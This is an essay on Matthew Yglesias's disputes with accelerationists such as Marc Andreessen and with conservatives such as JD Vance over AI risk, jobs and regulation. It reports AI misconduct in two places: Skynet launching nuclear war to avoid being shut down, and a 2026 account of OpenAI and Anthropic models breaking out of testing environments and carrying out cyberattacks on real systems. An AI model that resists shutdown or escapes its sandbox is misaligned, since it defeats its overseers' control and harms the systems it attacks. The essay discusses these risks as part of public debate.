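# Matthew Yglesias's replies to tech accelerationists and conservative AI risk skeptics

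## Who Yglesias is and whom he is arguing with

Matthew Yglesias is an American journalist who writes about economics and public policy, mostly in Slow Boring, a newsletter he started in November 2020. He favors economic growth and new technology, and he has spent much of his career arguing against rules that hinder them. He also thinks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous, possibly to human survival, and that its developers should not race ahead. These views have put him in dispute with technologists who want AI developed as fast as possible and with conservatives who play down its risks or resist its regulation.

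### A writer in favor of growth

Yglesias studied philosophy at Harvard and began blogging in 2002, while still a student. He wrote for *The American Prospect*, *The Atlantic* and *Slate*, and in 2014 he founded the news site Vox with Ezra Klein and Melissa Bell. He left Vox in November 2020 because he wanted more freedom to challenge the outlook of the young college graduates around him. In 2021 his Twitter account was among those that Biden administration staff most commonly followed.

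His politics are center-left and friendly to markets. He supports free trade and has long backed the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants to let builders put up more housing. In *One Billion Americans* (September 2020), probably the plainest statement of his outlook, he argues that the United States is not overcrowded and should aim for a population of one billion as a counterweight to China, through measures including more immigration and more public spending on child care. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him about the book in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Matt Yglesias on Why the Population is Too Damn Low* (2020), whose title plays on that of his earlier book, *The Rent Is Too Damn High*.

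Yglesias also does not think that more safety regulation is always better. After a garment factory collapsed in Dhaka in 2013, he argued in a column that Bangladesh should have lower safety standards than rich countries, because a poor country could not afford theirs. The column was widely criticized. He stood by his position but added that the real problem was enforcing existing laws.

Much of this is close to the view of techno-optimists, who see technology as the main source of human welfare and think society does too much to obstruct it. In the Slow Boring essay *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, from October 2023, Yglesias agrees with much of their view before explaining where he differs. He agrees that Western societies took a bad turn in the 1970s. The oil crises and growing worry about coal smoke should have made the value of nuclear power clear, but activists instead won regulations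 so heavy that new plants became uneconomic. Some leaders of that movement objected to cheap energy itself. He quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who both feared what people would do with it. Without that movement, he thinks, every country might have cleaned up its electricity supply as thoroughly as France did, and he sees the legacy of the same ideas in current fights over where to put renewable energy and transmission lines.

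Yglesias also shares a Silicon Valley complaint about intellectual life. He writes that highly verbal people dominate it but contribute little to technology, so they overrate activists and polemicists and underrate engineers. The usual reply to critics of technology, that they dislike progress, therefore doesn't work well against him.

### How he came to take AI risk seriously

Yglesias dates his interest in AI risk to a March 2021 episode of *The Weeds*, Vox's policy podcast, on which he hosted Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covered the subject for Vox. He played a clip from *Terminator 2*, said he had loved the film as a kid, and asked whether the danger in it was real. Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots who come to loathe humanity had damaged serious work on the subject. Skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism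 Forum, recorded the exchange in a post and thought Piper should have said yes.

Soon afterward Yglesias talked with Holden Karnofsky, whom he had known for years. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and helped to lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before joining the AI company Anthropic, according to the notes for the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that the right kind of AI could make progress accelerate explosively, so that a future most people place centuries away might arrive soon. The worry was unfamiliar to Yglesias, but the argument began with growth, his main subject. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, however, Yglesias (2026) emphasizes Karnofsky himself, whom he had "always taken very seriously."

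He has talked regularly with people in AI safety ever since, and by his own account this made him worse at recognizing news. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned out of fear that a sufficiently powerful model might lead to human extinction. The resignation became a national story, but Yglesias had at first made little of it because he had long known that the AI companies were full of people who thought their work might kill everyone.

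Coxon feared recursive self-improvement, which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes as "the ability of powerful models to build ever-more powerful AI." If each generation speeds up work on the next, this could lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

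Yglesias calls people who worry about AI risk "safetyists." In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) writes that they believe AI's capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. He objects to the more common label, "doomer," because most of them do not think humanity is doomed. Their estimates of the chance of disaster vary enormously, and he gives 5 percent and 85 percent as examples.

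### The case for Terminator analogies

Yglesias returned to his question to Piper in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on April 12, 2022, more than seven months before the release of ChatGPT. A student who hoped to work in AI safety had complained to him that hardly any of his peers at a top school were aware of the subject, and felt that a professional opinion writer should help. Yglesias thought the issue was serious but struggled to find anything useful to say about it until the post by skluug gave him something to build on.

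Yglesias begins with the plot of *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2*, in which a military AI system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends an android back in time to deal with the survivors' leader. Most viewers remember the android, because Arnold Schwarzenegger plays him and he is on screen most of the time. Anyone who hears that catastrophic AI risk is like *The Terminator* and pictures a strong man in a leather jacket with a shotgun will reasonably think the speaker is an idiot. For Yglesias, the relevant event is the nuclear war, which happens offscreen and requires no robots.

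The two films differ on why Skynet starts the war. In the first, a resistance fighter explains that people had trusted new defense computers to run everything, and that the system came to see all humans as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side." In the Slow Boring essay's interpretation, the system had been ordered to eliminate threats and applied that order to everybody. Its makers wanted a machine that could think faster and better than a person and could improve itself, but those same abilities kept them from fully understanding what it was thinking.

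In *Terminator 2*, the operators are frightened by how fast Skynet is learning and try to shut it down. That would stop it from achieving its goals, so it fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Neither version involves hatred, which Piper had found ridiculous, and skluug emphasizes this. Skynet is a fair illustration of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and removing obstacles.

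Yglesias also takes up the researchers who thought that the films had scared people for nothing. A BBC article had quoted one of them, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook's AI laboratory, as saying that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was not going to happen. Part of the case was that existing systems each did one thing, such as playing Go or recognizing faces. Yglesias accepts that these differ from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do mental work of every kind, and that nobody fears a Go program. The article also emphasized how far AI was from controlling a body. He calls this a red herring, since a computer can obviously fire a missile. The remaining question is whether a machine could learn as explosively as Skynet does. On this he observes only that computers have a record of very rapid progress and that AI seemed to be moving fast. In the previous two weeks, a French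 program had beaten eight world champions at bridge, OpenAI had released the image generator DALL-E 2, and Google had released PaLM, a language model.

This is the weakest part of the essay. Fast progress in 2022 did not prove that AI would reach superintelligence, and Yglesias, who here calls himself "not so smart," hardly claims that it did. Still, developments since then have supported his hunch about speed much more than the article's picture of AI as a player of board games.

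The remaining steps are about what to do. Yglesias takes *Terminator 2* to suggest that people must worry about the design of a dangerous system before they create it, because trying to disable it afterward could be catastrophic. Its heroine, Sarah Connor, tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research program behind it. In *Terminator 3* it turns out that she only delayed it, which Yglesias finds realistic because the American military competes with those of Russia and China, and none of them will stop while the others continue. He thinks a law against AI research would leave the work to China. William Gibson's novels have a "Turing Police" who enforce a ban on AGI, but for the United States to adopt such a ban alone would be unilateral disarmament. The only way out he sees is the hard one of a research program that solves the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe.

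The analogy's defenders admit several of its gaps. skluug concedes that the films leave out most of what makes superintelligence frightening, since humans and machines fight on roughly equal terms, and that many researchers expect AI to fail in ways other than a sudden attack by a single system. Yglesias recommends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a better treatment, though he admits to having "kinda skimmed" it, and he is not sure that public awareness of the problem matters much. He claims only that the films raise the right question in a form that millions of people already know, and that safety researchers lose something when they disown it.

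Yglesias was still defending that intuition in 2026. He observed that opponents of AI regulation sometimes dismiss the people who worried about AI first as weirdos and sometimes as mainstream science-fiction writers. He thinks both descriptions are partly right, though neither bears on whether the danger is real. It is normal to feel that a superior nonhuman intelligence would be dangerous, but it was eccentric to build a career on that feeling ten years ago, when superintelligence seemed far-fetched.

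### The accelerationists and the conservatives

When Yglesias wrote about Skynet in April 2022, he was mostly answering researchers who found the worry silly. A more organized opposition appeared the following month, when a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism," or e/acc, an online movement that promotes rapid AI development and opposes efforts to slow it. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) traces the movement to late-night audio conversations on Twitter early in the Covid pandemic, among engineers frustrated by the bureaucracy of large technology companies. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In a recorded discussion from March 2023, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos recalled that the group bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement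 that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose name e/acc parodies.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base their theory on thermodynamics. They argue that the universe favors matter that captures free energy, that life and intelligence are ways of capturing it, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources toward whatever serves civilization. They add a theorem from evolutionary biology, according to which the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They reason that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that regulators' models are too simple for such a chaotic system, so markets should find the uses of a new technology. The argument is loose, since a theorem about the pace of adaptation gives little reassurance about an error that wipes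 out the whole population. The *Notes* also profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, which some readers found chilling. However, Asparouhova reports that both founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, though they do not want fear to steer the technology.

Marc Andreessen is the movement's best-known sympathizer and Yglesias's main target among technologists. He helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, then co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. Yuval Levin's *For Whom Shall We Build?* (2024) describes Andreessen's April 2020 essay "It's Time to Build" as a call to return to producing the infrastructure of a prosperous future. Yglesias could have endorsed most of that, but the two disagree about AI. In June 2023 Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the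 World," which Meyer calls a screed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). Andreessen followed it that October with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).

Conservative opponents of AI regulation, of whom Vice President JD Vance is the most prominent, usually make more ordinary arguments. They say that early rules will stifle an industry before anyone knows what it can do, and that large companies will welcome such rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. They say that if America slows down, China will take the lead and gain the military power that comes with it. They also expect regulators to use "safety" as a pretext for controlling speech or business. Yglesias is familiar with these arguments. He has complained about overregulation for years, and in 2022 he made the point about China himself, concluding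 from it that safety research was needed.

The two groups share some people and slogans. The investor Peter Thiel backed Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, and after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several technology figures used language close to e/acc's to welcome the prospect of deregulation. But e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites. The movement's hope that intelligence will outgrow the human body is also hard to reconcile with religious conservatism.

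They can also disagree about what AI is. A true accelerationist agrees with the safetyists that it will transform the world. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) thinks such people are few. He calls most of those who dismiss "doomers" normalizers, who treat AI as another technology product, like crypto or social media, and doubt that superintelligence is coming. A conservative who mainly worries about overregulation may well be a normalizer, but one who believes the race with China will decide who rules the world can hardly be, so Yglesias needs a different argument for each.

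## The reply to Andreessen and the accelerationists

### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen's firm, a16z, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on June 6, 2023. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* (Guzman, 2023) described it as a nearly 7,000-word manifesto. In it Andreessen defines AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He credits human intelligence with nearly everything that has raised living standards and expects AI to extend that intelligence in every field. He sees public alarm about AI as a moral panic like those over electric lighting, cars and radio.

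He then works through five fears and rejects four of them. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error." He argues that evolution made animals fight to survive, but AI is mathematics and code, and it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will." He also thinks the fear is unscientific, because the people who hold it mostly cannot tell him what would refute it or how anyone would know danger was close.

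Andreessen answers worries about jobs and inequality with standard market economics. Machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new work. The owners of a technology get richest by selling it to as many people as possible, so its benefits spread. As for harmful speech, he expects any rules on what AI may produce to grow into censorship, as he thinks they did on social media. He accepts one fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and would respond by enforcing existing laws, banning any new harmful use that turns up, and using AI for defense. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will win the AI race, so he wants the United States to push AI into its economy as fast as it can.

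Andreessen also attacks his opponents' motives. He borrows economists' Prohibition-era distinction between "Baptists," who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "Bootleggers," who stood to profit from the ban. He argues that the Bootleggers usually win, citing the big banks that Congress meant to rein in after the 2008 financial crisis and that are now much larger. He counts professional AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers because they earn a living from the fear, and he calls the wider movement a cult. But Andreessen has a financial interest too, and he ends the essay by saying that his firm is "thrilled" to back as many AI engineers as it can.

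In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, posted on October 16, 2023, Andreessen mostly stops answering objections and issues declarations instead. He writes that everything good comes from growth and that technology is the only perpetual source of growth. He endorses "accelerationism," by which he means deliberately driving technological development forward. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and other causes, so slowing it down will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder." He describes a six-decade demoralization campaign whose names include "existential risk," "tech ethics" and "risk management." His list of patron saints begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc.

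### The techno-optimist's fallacy

Yglesias had wanted to write against this way of thinking before Andreessen published his manifesto. In the Slow Boring essay, he explains that he kept abandoning his drafts because the error seemed so obvious that he suspected he was attacking a straw man. The manifesto, with "techno-optimist" in its title, gave him a real example.

Yglesias agrees that technological progress has on the whole improved human life enormously, probably more than anything else has. He objects when techno-optimists infer from this that every new technology is good, so that it is never wise to worry about a particular one. That doesn't follow, because technology can be hugely beneficial overall even if some technologies are harmful. Yglesias doubts that many people believe the conclusion once they think of a concrete case. He suspects that techno-optimists are so annoyed by Luddites,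 socialists and opponents of growth that they have talked themselves into the opposite view, or at least into saying that they hold it.

His main counterexample is fentanyl, whose makers and distributors had become far more productive over the previous decade. In most industries that would be good news. Yglesias assumes that nearly all techno-optimists live around San Francisco and dislike the open drug use there, so he is confident they would call this advance bad. They would presumably like it even less if stores nationwide sold and advertised the drug. Yet he considers pharmaceutical research and manufacturing in general a great benefit to humanity. He makes the same point about crack, slot machines and snack foods that companies engineer to be hard to stop eating. He also says the invention of cigarettes "was not so great for humanity," although it was good that people learned to dry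 herbs and make matches.

He also discusses a passage in which Andreessen credits inventions with solving problems: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric lighting for darkness, heating for cold, air conditioning for heat, vaccines for pandemics and the internet for isolation. Yglesias points out that the other five routinely save lives, while the internet had let him waste an hour the night before on a video of someone making meatball subs. The people who built ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, disagree about whether they wanted to share scarce supercomputers or to survive a nuclear attack, but none of them was trying to cure loneliness, and people have not become less lonely since. He thinks the internet has mostly made life less boring, probably with many drawbacks.

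The internet is a shrewd example because it is the invention on the list that made Silicon Valley's fortunes. But it is weaker evidence than fentanyl, because a reader can think the internet did little for loneliness and still consider it a great benefit for other reasons.

Like Yglesias, VentureBeat took Andreessen to believe that technological progress powered by free markets will "invariably" make society better. Andreessen's own words are less absolute. In the a16z essay he grants that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes." Even in the manifesto he claims only that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created, and a person can believe this while admitting that fentanyl is a disaster. But he also calls "risk management" an enemy, so admitting that some risks are real makes little difference to his position.

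Andreessen makes the same mistake with a statistic in the manifesto. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio." But an average doesn't show that any particular invention will benefit society, and an invention's effects on other people can be harmful as well as beneficial.

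### The step to artificial intelligence

Yglesias admits in the Slow Boring essay that his cases are outlandish. He chose them because he thinks Andreessen wants to influence the AI debate without arguing the specifics, by turning a general liking for progress into support for one project, the rush to build superintelligence. This criticism is fair to the manifesto but not to Andreessen's June 2023 essay, which makes many specific arguments. Yglesias doesn't answer that essay's toaster comparison or its theory of jobs.

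Yglesias argues by comparison. If aliens with advanced technology were going to arrive tomorrow, most people would be a little excited and also pretty scared, because the possible gains and losses would both be very large. Ships that could cross the ocean were not good news for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. He adds that history has gone well partly by luck. If the Nazis had won the Second World War, people might now be praising technological progress and "Aryan values" together.

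Yglesias's two main comparisons support different fears. The ships did what their owners wanted, and other people suffered for it, which is close to what Andreessen fears from China. Only the aliens resemble an AI that humans do not control, and that comparison will persuade only readers who already accept that a machine could act on aims of its own. Andreessen denies this. His denial is weak, because a chess program pursues victory without being alive. Yglesias described something similar in 2022, when he explained how Skynet could turn on humanity by applying an order too broadly, but he doesn't make that argument against Andreessen.

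The fallacy essay refutes the claim that all technology is good, but it does not show that AI is dangerous, and Yglesias hardly says it does. He writes that he is not qualified to judge whether the laboratories' talk of superintelligence is "total bullshit," though their progress over the previous five years keeps him from dismissing it. He claims only that if they can build what they describe, it is "self-evidently risky." Anyone who denies this has to give a reason specific to AI.

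Andreessen could argue more modestly that because most technologies have turned out well and most panics about them were wrong, AI will probably turn out well too. That argument is not a fallacy, and the counterexample of cigarettes does not refute it. But history is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because if a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be around to record it. The argument also assumes that superintelligence belongs in the same class as radio. Yglesias's remark that specific questions have no answers "at such a high level of generality" applies here as well.

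### Whom to trust with the decision

A reader made a better objection in a comment under the Slow Boring essay, suggesting that it was a straw man to say techno-optimists believe all progress is good. The reader said they believe it is a bad idea to let activists and officials decide which progress to allow, because those people are generally not smart enough to contribute to technology.

Much in the manifesto supports this. Andreessen relies on Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He wants decisions made by "the people with actual information," and he accuses unelected experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives." He also blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people may use it, for holding back nuclear power.

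Yglesias answers part of the objection. He agrees that activists did great damage in the case of nuclear power, but he denies that the right amount of regulation is therefore zero. He observes that most technology is usable only because of safeguards. The fentanyl example also supports his argument, because drug laws limit who may make and sell a drug as well as punishing people for causing harm. A techno-optimist who supports those limits already trusts officials with some decisions about technology.

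Yglesias does not show, however, that officials would make good decisions about AI. Lawmakers know what fentanyl does, but rules against superintelligence would have to anticipate a machine that nobody has built. Andreessen's preference for banning harmful uses as they appear has advantages in that situation, but only if lawmakers could still pass a ban after the first serious failure. On catastrophic risk, the two men disagree about whether that would be possible, and the October 2023 essay does not address the question.

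The commenter is also wrong about who worries about AI, since many of the most worried people are building it. Andreessen concedes in the a16z essay that some of the "true believers" are real innovators, and he supposes that they exaggerate the danger to seem important. Yglesias answered attacks of this sort in 2026, without naming Andreessen. He writes that the eccentrics who worried early also showed a lot of foresight about technology and business, that many became very rich, and that founders of successful long-shot companies tend to be a bit weird. He asks skeptics to focus on their doubts about the risk itself.

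### Normalizers and true accelerationists

By August 2024 Yglesias was explaining the quarrel differently. He thought "doomers" and "optimists," the usual names for the two sides, were both wrong. An unregulated market in electricity generation would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers." Similarly, most people with safety concerns about AI think it could doom humanity only if its developers plow ahead heedlessly.

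Yglesias thinks most of the supposed optimists do not expect very much from AI. Like the people who call the industry a bubble, they often see AI as the latest turn in Silicon Valley's hype cycle, but they like the cycle better. Both groups are normalizers, or "superintelligence skeptics," as he puts it, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Some worry about biased algorithms or monopolies, while others are excited about startups or complain that the media is unfair to founders. He thinks there may be a handful of true accelerationists, who sincerely want silicon-based intelligences to supplant humanity.

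By this argument, the debate so often resolves nothing because the two sides are discussing different technologies. Safety advocates talk about controlling a superintelligence, while investors talk about the cost of compliance. If Yglesias is right, praise of progress in general is irrelevant, and the two sides should be arguing about whether superintelligence is coming.

Andreessen fits badly into the division between people who doubt that superintelligence is coming and people who want it to replace humanity. He writes as a normalizer when he calls AI a program like any other and compares it to a toaster. But in the manifesto he expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand human capabilities "to unimagined heights," and he insists that machines will go on serving people. He seems to believe in something close to superintelligence without believing that it could have aims of its own,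 a view that belongs to neither group.

True accelerationists are few partly because Yglesias defines the term so narrowly. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* uses it for anyone who thinks that faster technological progress is nearly always better and regulation nearly always bad. By that definition, accelerationists were running Washington's AI policy at the time, and President Trump was considering an order to punish states that regulated AI.

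They also have money. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a $100 million campaign group that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded. It started in August 2025 to support candidates who favored a "pro-AI agenda." As the title suggests, it did badly, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored a bill to regulate AI, gained support in his race for Congress after the group attacked him. Such campaigns depend little on how many people want machines to supplant humanity, because normalizers and accelerationists can back the same candidates.

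Yglesias mentioned Andreessen by name again in February 2026, but only as an example of an enthusiast for current AI models. He grouped him with the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, opposite skeptics such as Ross Barkan and John Ganz, and complained that both sides were arguing about the present. His reply to Andreessen addresses only the manifesto. Examples such as crack and cigarettes do not rebut the thermodynamic theory of e/acc, because that theory bases its optimism on physics.

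### DeLong's criticism

That complaint comes from Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, in which Yglesias describes an article he could not write. He had wanted to argue that if AI reduces the demand for lawyers and accountants, more talented people might become teachers. But AI could also make a traditional education less valuable, and it would keep improving during the years such a shift would take. He found that almost every medium-term policy question had become a question about the future of AI.

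In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, the economist Brad DeLong accuses Yglesias of having "half-drunk" the AI industry's Kool-Aid. By DeLong's account, Yglesias finds it plausible both that AI will level off as one more big invention and that it will explode into superintelligence, and does not know which to expect. Yglesias's case for the explosion rests on recursive self-improvement. He adds that the expected obstacles have not held AI back, since synthetic data works well when ordinary training data runs short. This reminds DeLong of the crypto enthusiasts who once filled San Francisco. He expects AI to matter more than crypto has, but sees no evidence of a "rapid total overturning of human society."

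DeLong supports this with a long history of technology. By his estimates, technology improved by perhaps 10 percent a century in the Middle Ages, 25 percent in the age of overseas empires and 100 percent in the Industrial Revolution. Since about 1875 the rate has been 2 percent a year. In each generation since then, about a fifth of the economy has gone through a revolution while the rest improved slowly, and now the learned professions are due for one. DeLong regards the accumulated knowledge of humanity as the real superintelligence. He sees AI as a much better way of searching and recombining that knowledge, which makes it one of "our tools, not our masters."

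These numbers support Yglesias's argument as much as DeLong's. At 2 percent a year, technology improves about sevenfold in a century, whereas in the previous age it only doubled. Technology improved faster in each new era than in any before it, and nobody could have predicted the change by extending the old rate. This history doesn't prove that AI will bring another such jump, but it is a weak reason to be confident that it won't. DeLong's remark about missing evidence also concerns AI as it was in February 2026, while Yglesias had asked what it would become.

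DeLong is more persuasive about what to do. He argues that people have to deal with the problems of the next decade whether or not superintelligence arrives, and that throwing up one's hands "is certainly not helpful." Yglesias had more or less admitted this. DeLong quotes him as saying that AI might create a golden opportunity to recruit better police officers or might end human control of the planet, and that this does not make a very good article. By September, Yglesias was writing about what the AI companies and the government should do.

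Andreessen lists DeLong among his patron saints. Although they are not allies on AI, both deny that it could become humanity's master, which is roughly what one would expect from Yglesias's account of the normalizers.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen doubts the safetyists for another reason. He has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could use. The idea is that anyone who really expected a catastrophe would bet on falling prices, so people who don't make that bet may not really believe one is coming. Cowen himself is not predicting a slowdown. He answered "Not much" in The Free Press in 2026 when asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

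Yglesias replied on September 10, 2026 that the investment advice he gets from safetyists is mostly bullish, an answer he expected Cowen to find unsatisfactory. He took their advice to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and did well. He did not take the advice to get a job at Anthropic and collect stock, which would also have paid off. Others recommend out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay only if the whole market rises substantially.

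He sees no inconsistency in this. Safetyists want new policies because of the danger of extinction, but investors care about how transformative AI will be, and on that question safetyists agree with the most extreme optimists. In financial terms, the opposite of a safetyist is someone who thinks AI is a bubble.

The logic is sound up to a point, because nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, but it works less well for people who think extinction is likely. Suppose that AI shares will double in value if humanity survives and be worth nothing if it does not. For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, $100 in shares has an expected value of $190. For someone who puts it at 85 percent, the expected value is $30, and that person would do better to spend the money now. Yglesias acknowledges that the size of the risk makes a mathematical difference, but he thinks the difference matters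 only to financial professionals.

Yglesias concedes that this is also a problem for the safetyists. He finds it "a little embarrassing" for them that their view is not easier to tell apart from optimism about AI. A safetyist who made money on Nvidia was right about the demand for chips, but an optimist who expected no danger would have made the same money. Yglesias puts some of the blame on the optimists, who take their own label for safetyists, "doomer," literally and then wonder why safetyists do not act as if the world were ending.

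## The reply to conservatives who play down AI risk

### Vance on bank tellers and truck drivers

Yglesias's main criticism of JD Vance is about jobs and economic policy, not human extinction. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at *The New York Times*, interviewed Vance in May 2025. Douthat asked about the downsides of AI, "not even on the apocalyptic scale," but in how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence (Oks 2026, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*). Vance answered that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. He said that people in the 1970s predicted that cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers today than when the machine was invented, doing slightly different work for pretty good wages.

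In Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Yglesias replies that teller employment kept growing for years after the cash machine arrived, but peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about 50 percent. Official figures show a slightly smaller drop. The government's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 607,960 tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 340,820 in May 2023, 44 percent fewer, and its figure for 2025 is 339,200. Vance's claim also holds, though barely. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers in 1970 at just under 300,000, and the American population has grown by about two-thirds since then.

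Yglesias mainly concludes that the timing of such changes is hard to predict. Vance's story would have convinced anyone who looked at the figures in 2007, and it would soon have misled them. Oks blames the iPhone for the later decline in teller jobs. That makes the example even less reassuring, because tellers kept their jobs despite the machine that people expected to replace them, then lost them to a different one.

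Vance also suggested that truck drivers might work more efficient hours, get more sleep and spend more of their time on the last mile of a delivery. Yglesias doubts it. Driverless taxis already operate in several American cities, so he sees no particular technical obstacle to automating the last mile too, and the economic appeal of a self-driving truck is that it eliminates the driver's job. "Lying to people won't help," he writes. His comparison with taxis is a little too quick, because trucks also have to be unloaded, and some drivers may well do local work for a while. But a company that kept paying drivers to sleep in the cab would lose much of the saving, so even Vance's optimistic scenario probably employs fewer people.

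His best point is about trade. He writes that Vance would "roast" anyone who defended trade by saying that it raises productivity. Moving much of the car industry's supply chain to Mexico did make the American industry more productive, but particular communities lost their jobs and, in an important sense, their whole purpose. Yglesias rejects the tariffs that Vance and Trump favor as a remedy. His complaint is that Vance understands, when the subject is trade, that a gain for the whole economy doesn't settle what happens to the people who lose. Vance could answer that a country has reasons to keep factories at home, and that automation doesn't send them abroad. That might justify a different industrial policy, but it would be little comfort to an out-of-work truck driver, and Douthat had asked about such workers.

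A reader noted in the comments that Yglesias had once sounded rather like Vance. In a 2015 Vox article, "The Automation Myth," he told people to be terrified that robots would not take their jobs, because productivity would then stagnate. He still largely holds this view. In the notes to a July 2026 Slow Boring podcast, he describes his view of AI and work as "extreme optimism" about making human toil unnecessary, but he wants people to take the prospect seriously enough to manage it so that the benefits are widely shared.

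Yglesias thinks Vance left out the work of managing AI's effects. House fires seem a minor problem today because people set up fire departments and wrote building codes, and Yglesias thinks AI will need the same sort of attention, including changes to taxes and transport policy. He suspects that Vance was reassuring technologists who fear that worried voters will bring about anti-AI rules. Still, he credits Vance with engaging with the subject, which he thought few Democrats were doing and Trump obviously wasn't. He mentions that AI progress might stall or end in "global doom," but he writes mostly about a case in between, a large but "normal" economic change, so a reader could accept his argument and still dismiss talk of extinction.

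### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

Extinction became a subject of national politics in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." Yglesias calls him a senior employee, but Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain by talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force companies to do so later.

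People had reason to listen, because that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) put the number of cyberattacks in OpenAI's case at more than 17,000. One target was the AI company Hugging Face. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, said that Coxon was "correct" and put the odds of a species-ending catastrophe above 10 percent, according to *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea.

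Yglesias thinks Coxon's resignation mattered because most people assume that anyone who believed AI was dangerous would not be building it. When executives warn about their own products, the public suspects marketing hype or a bid for favorable regulation, and some on the left suspect a distraction from issues such as jobs and algorithmic discrimination. Yglesias isn't sure that everyone with safety concerns should quit, but Coxon's decision to do so got the public's attention.

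It also brought a backlash. On September 14 Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) connects the posts to a claim already popular among Trump's Silicon Valley allies, that someone manufactured the panic. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex," and he and the other hosts of the "All In" podcast suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

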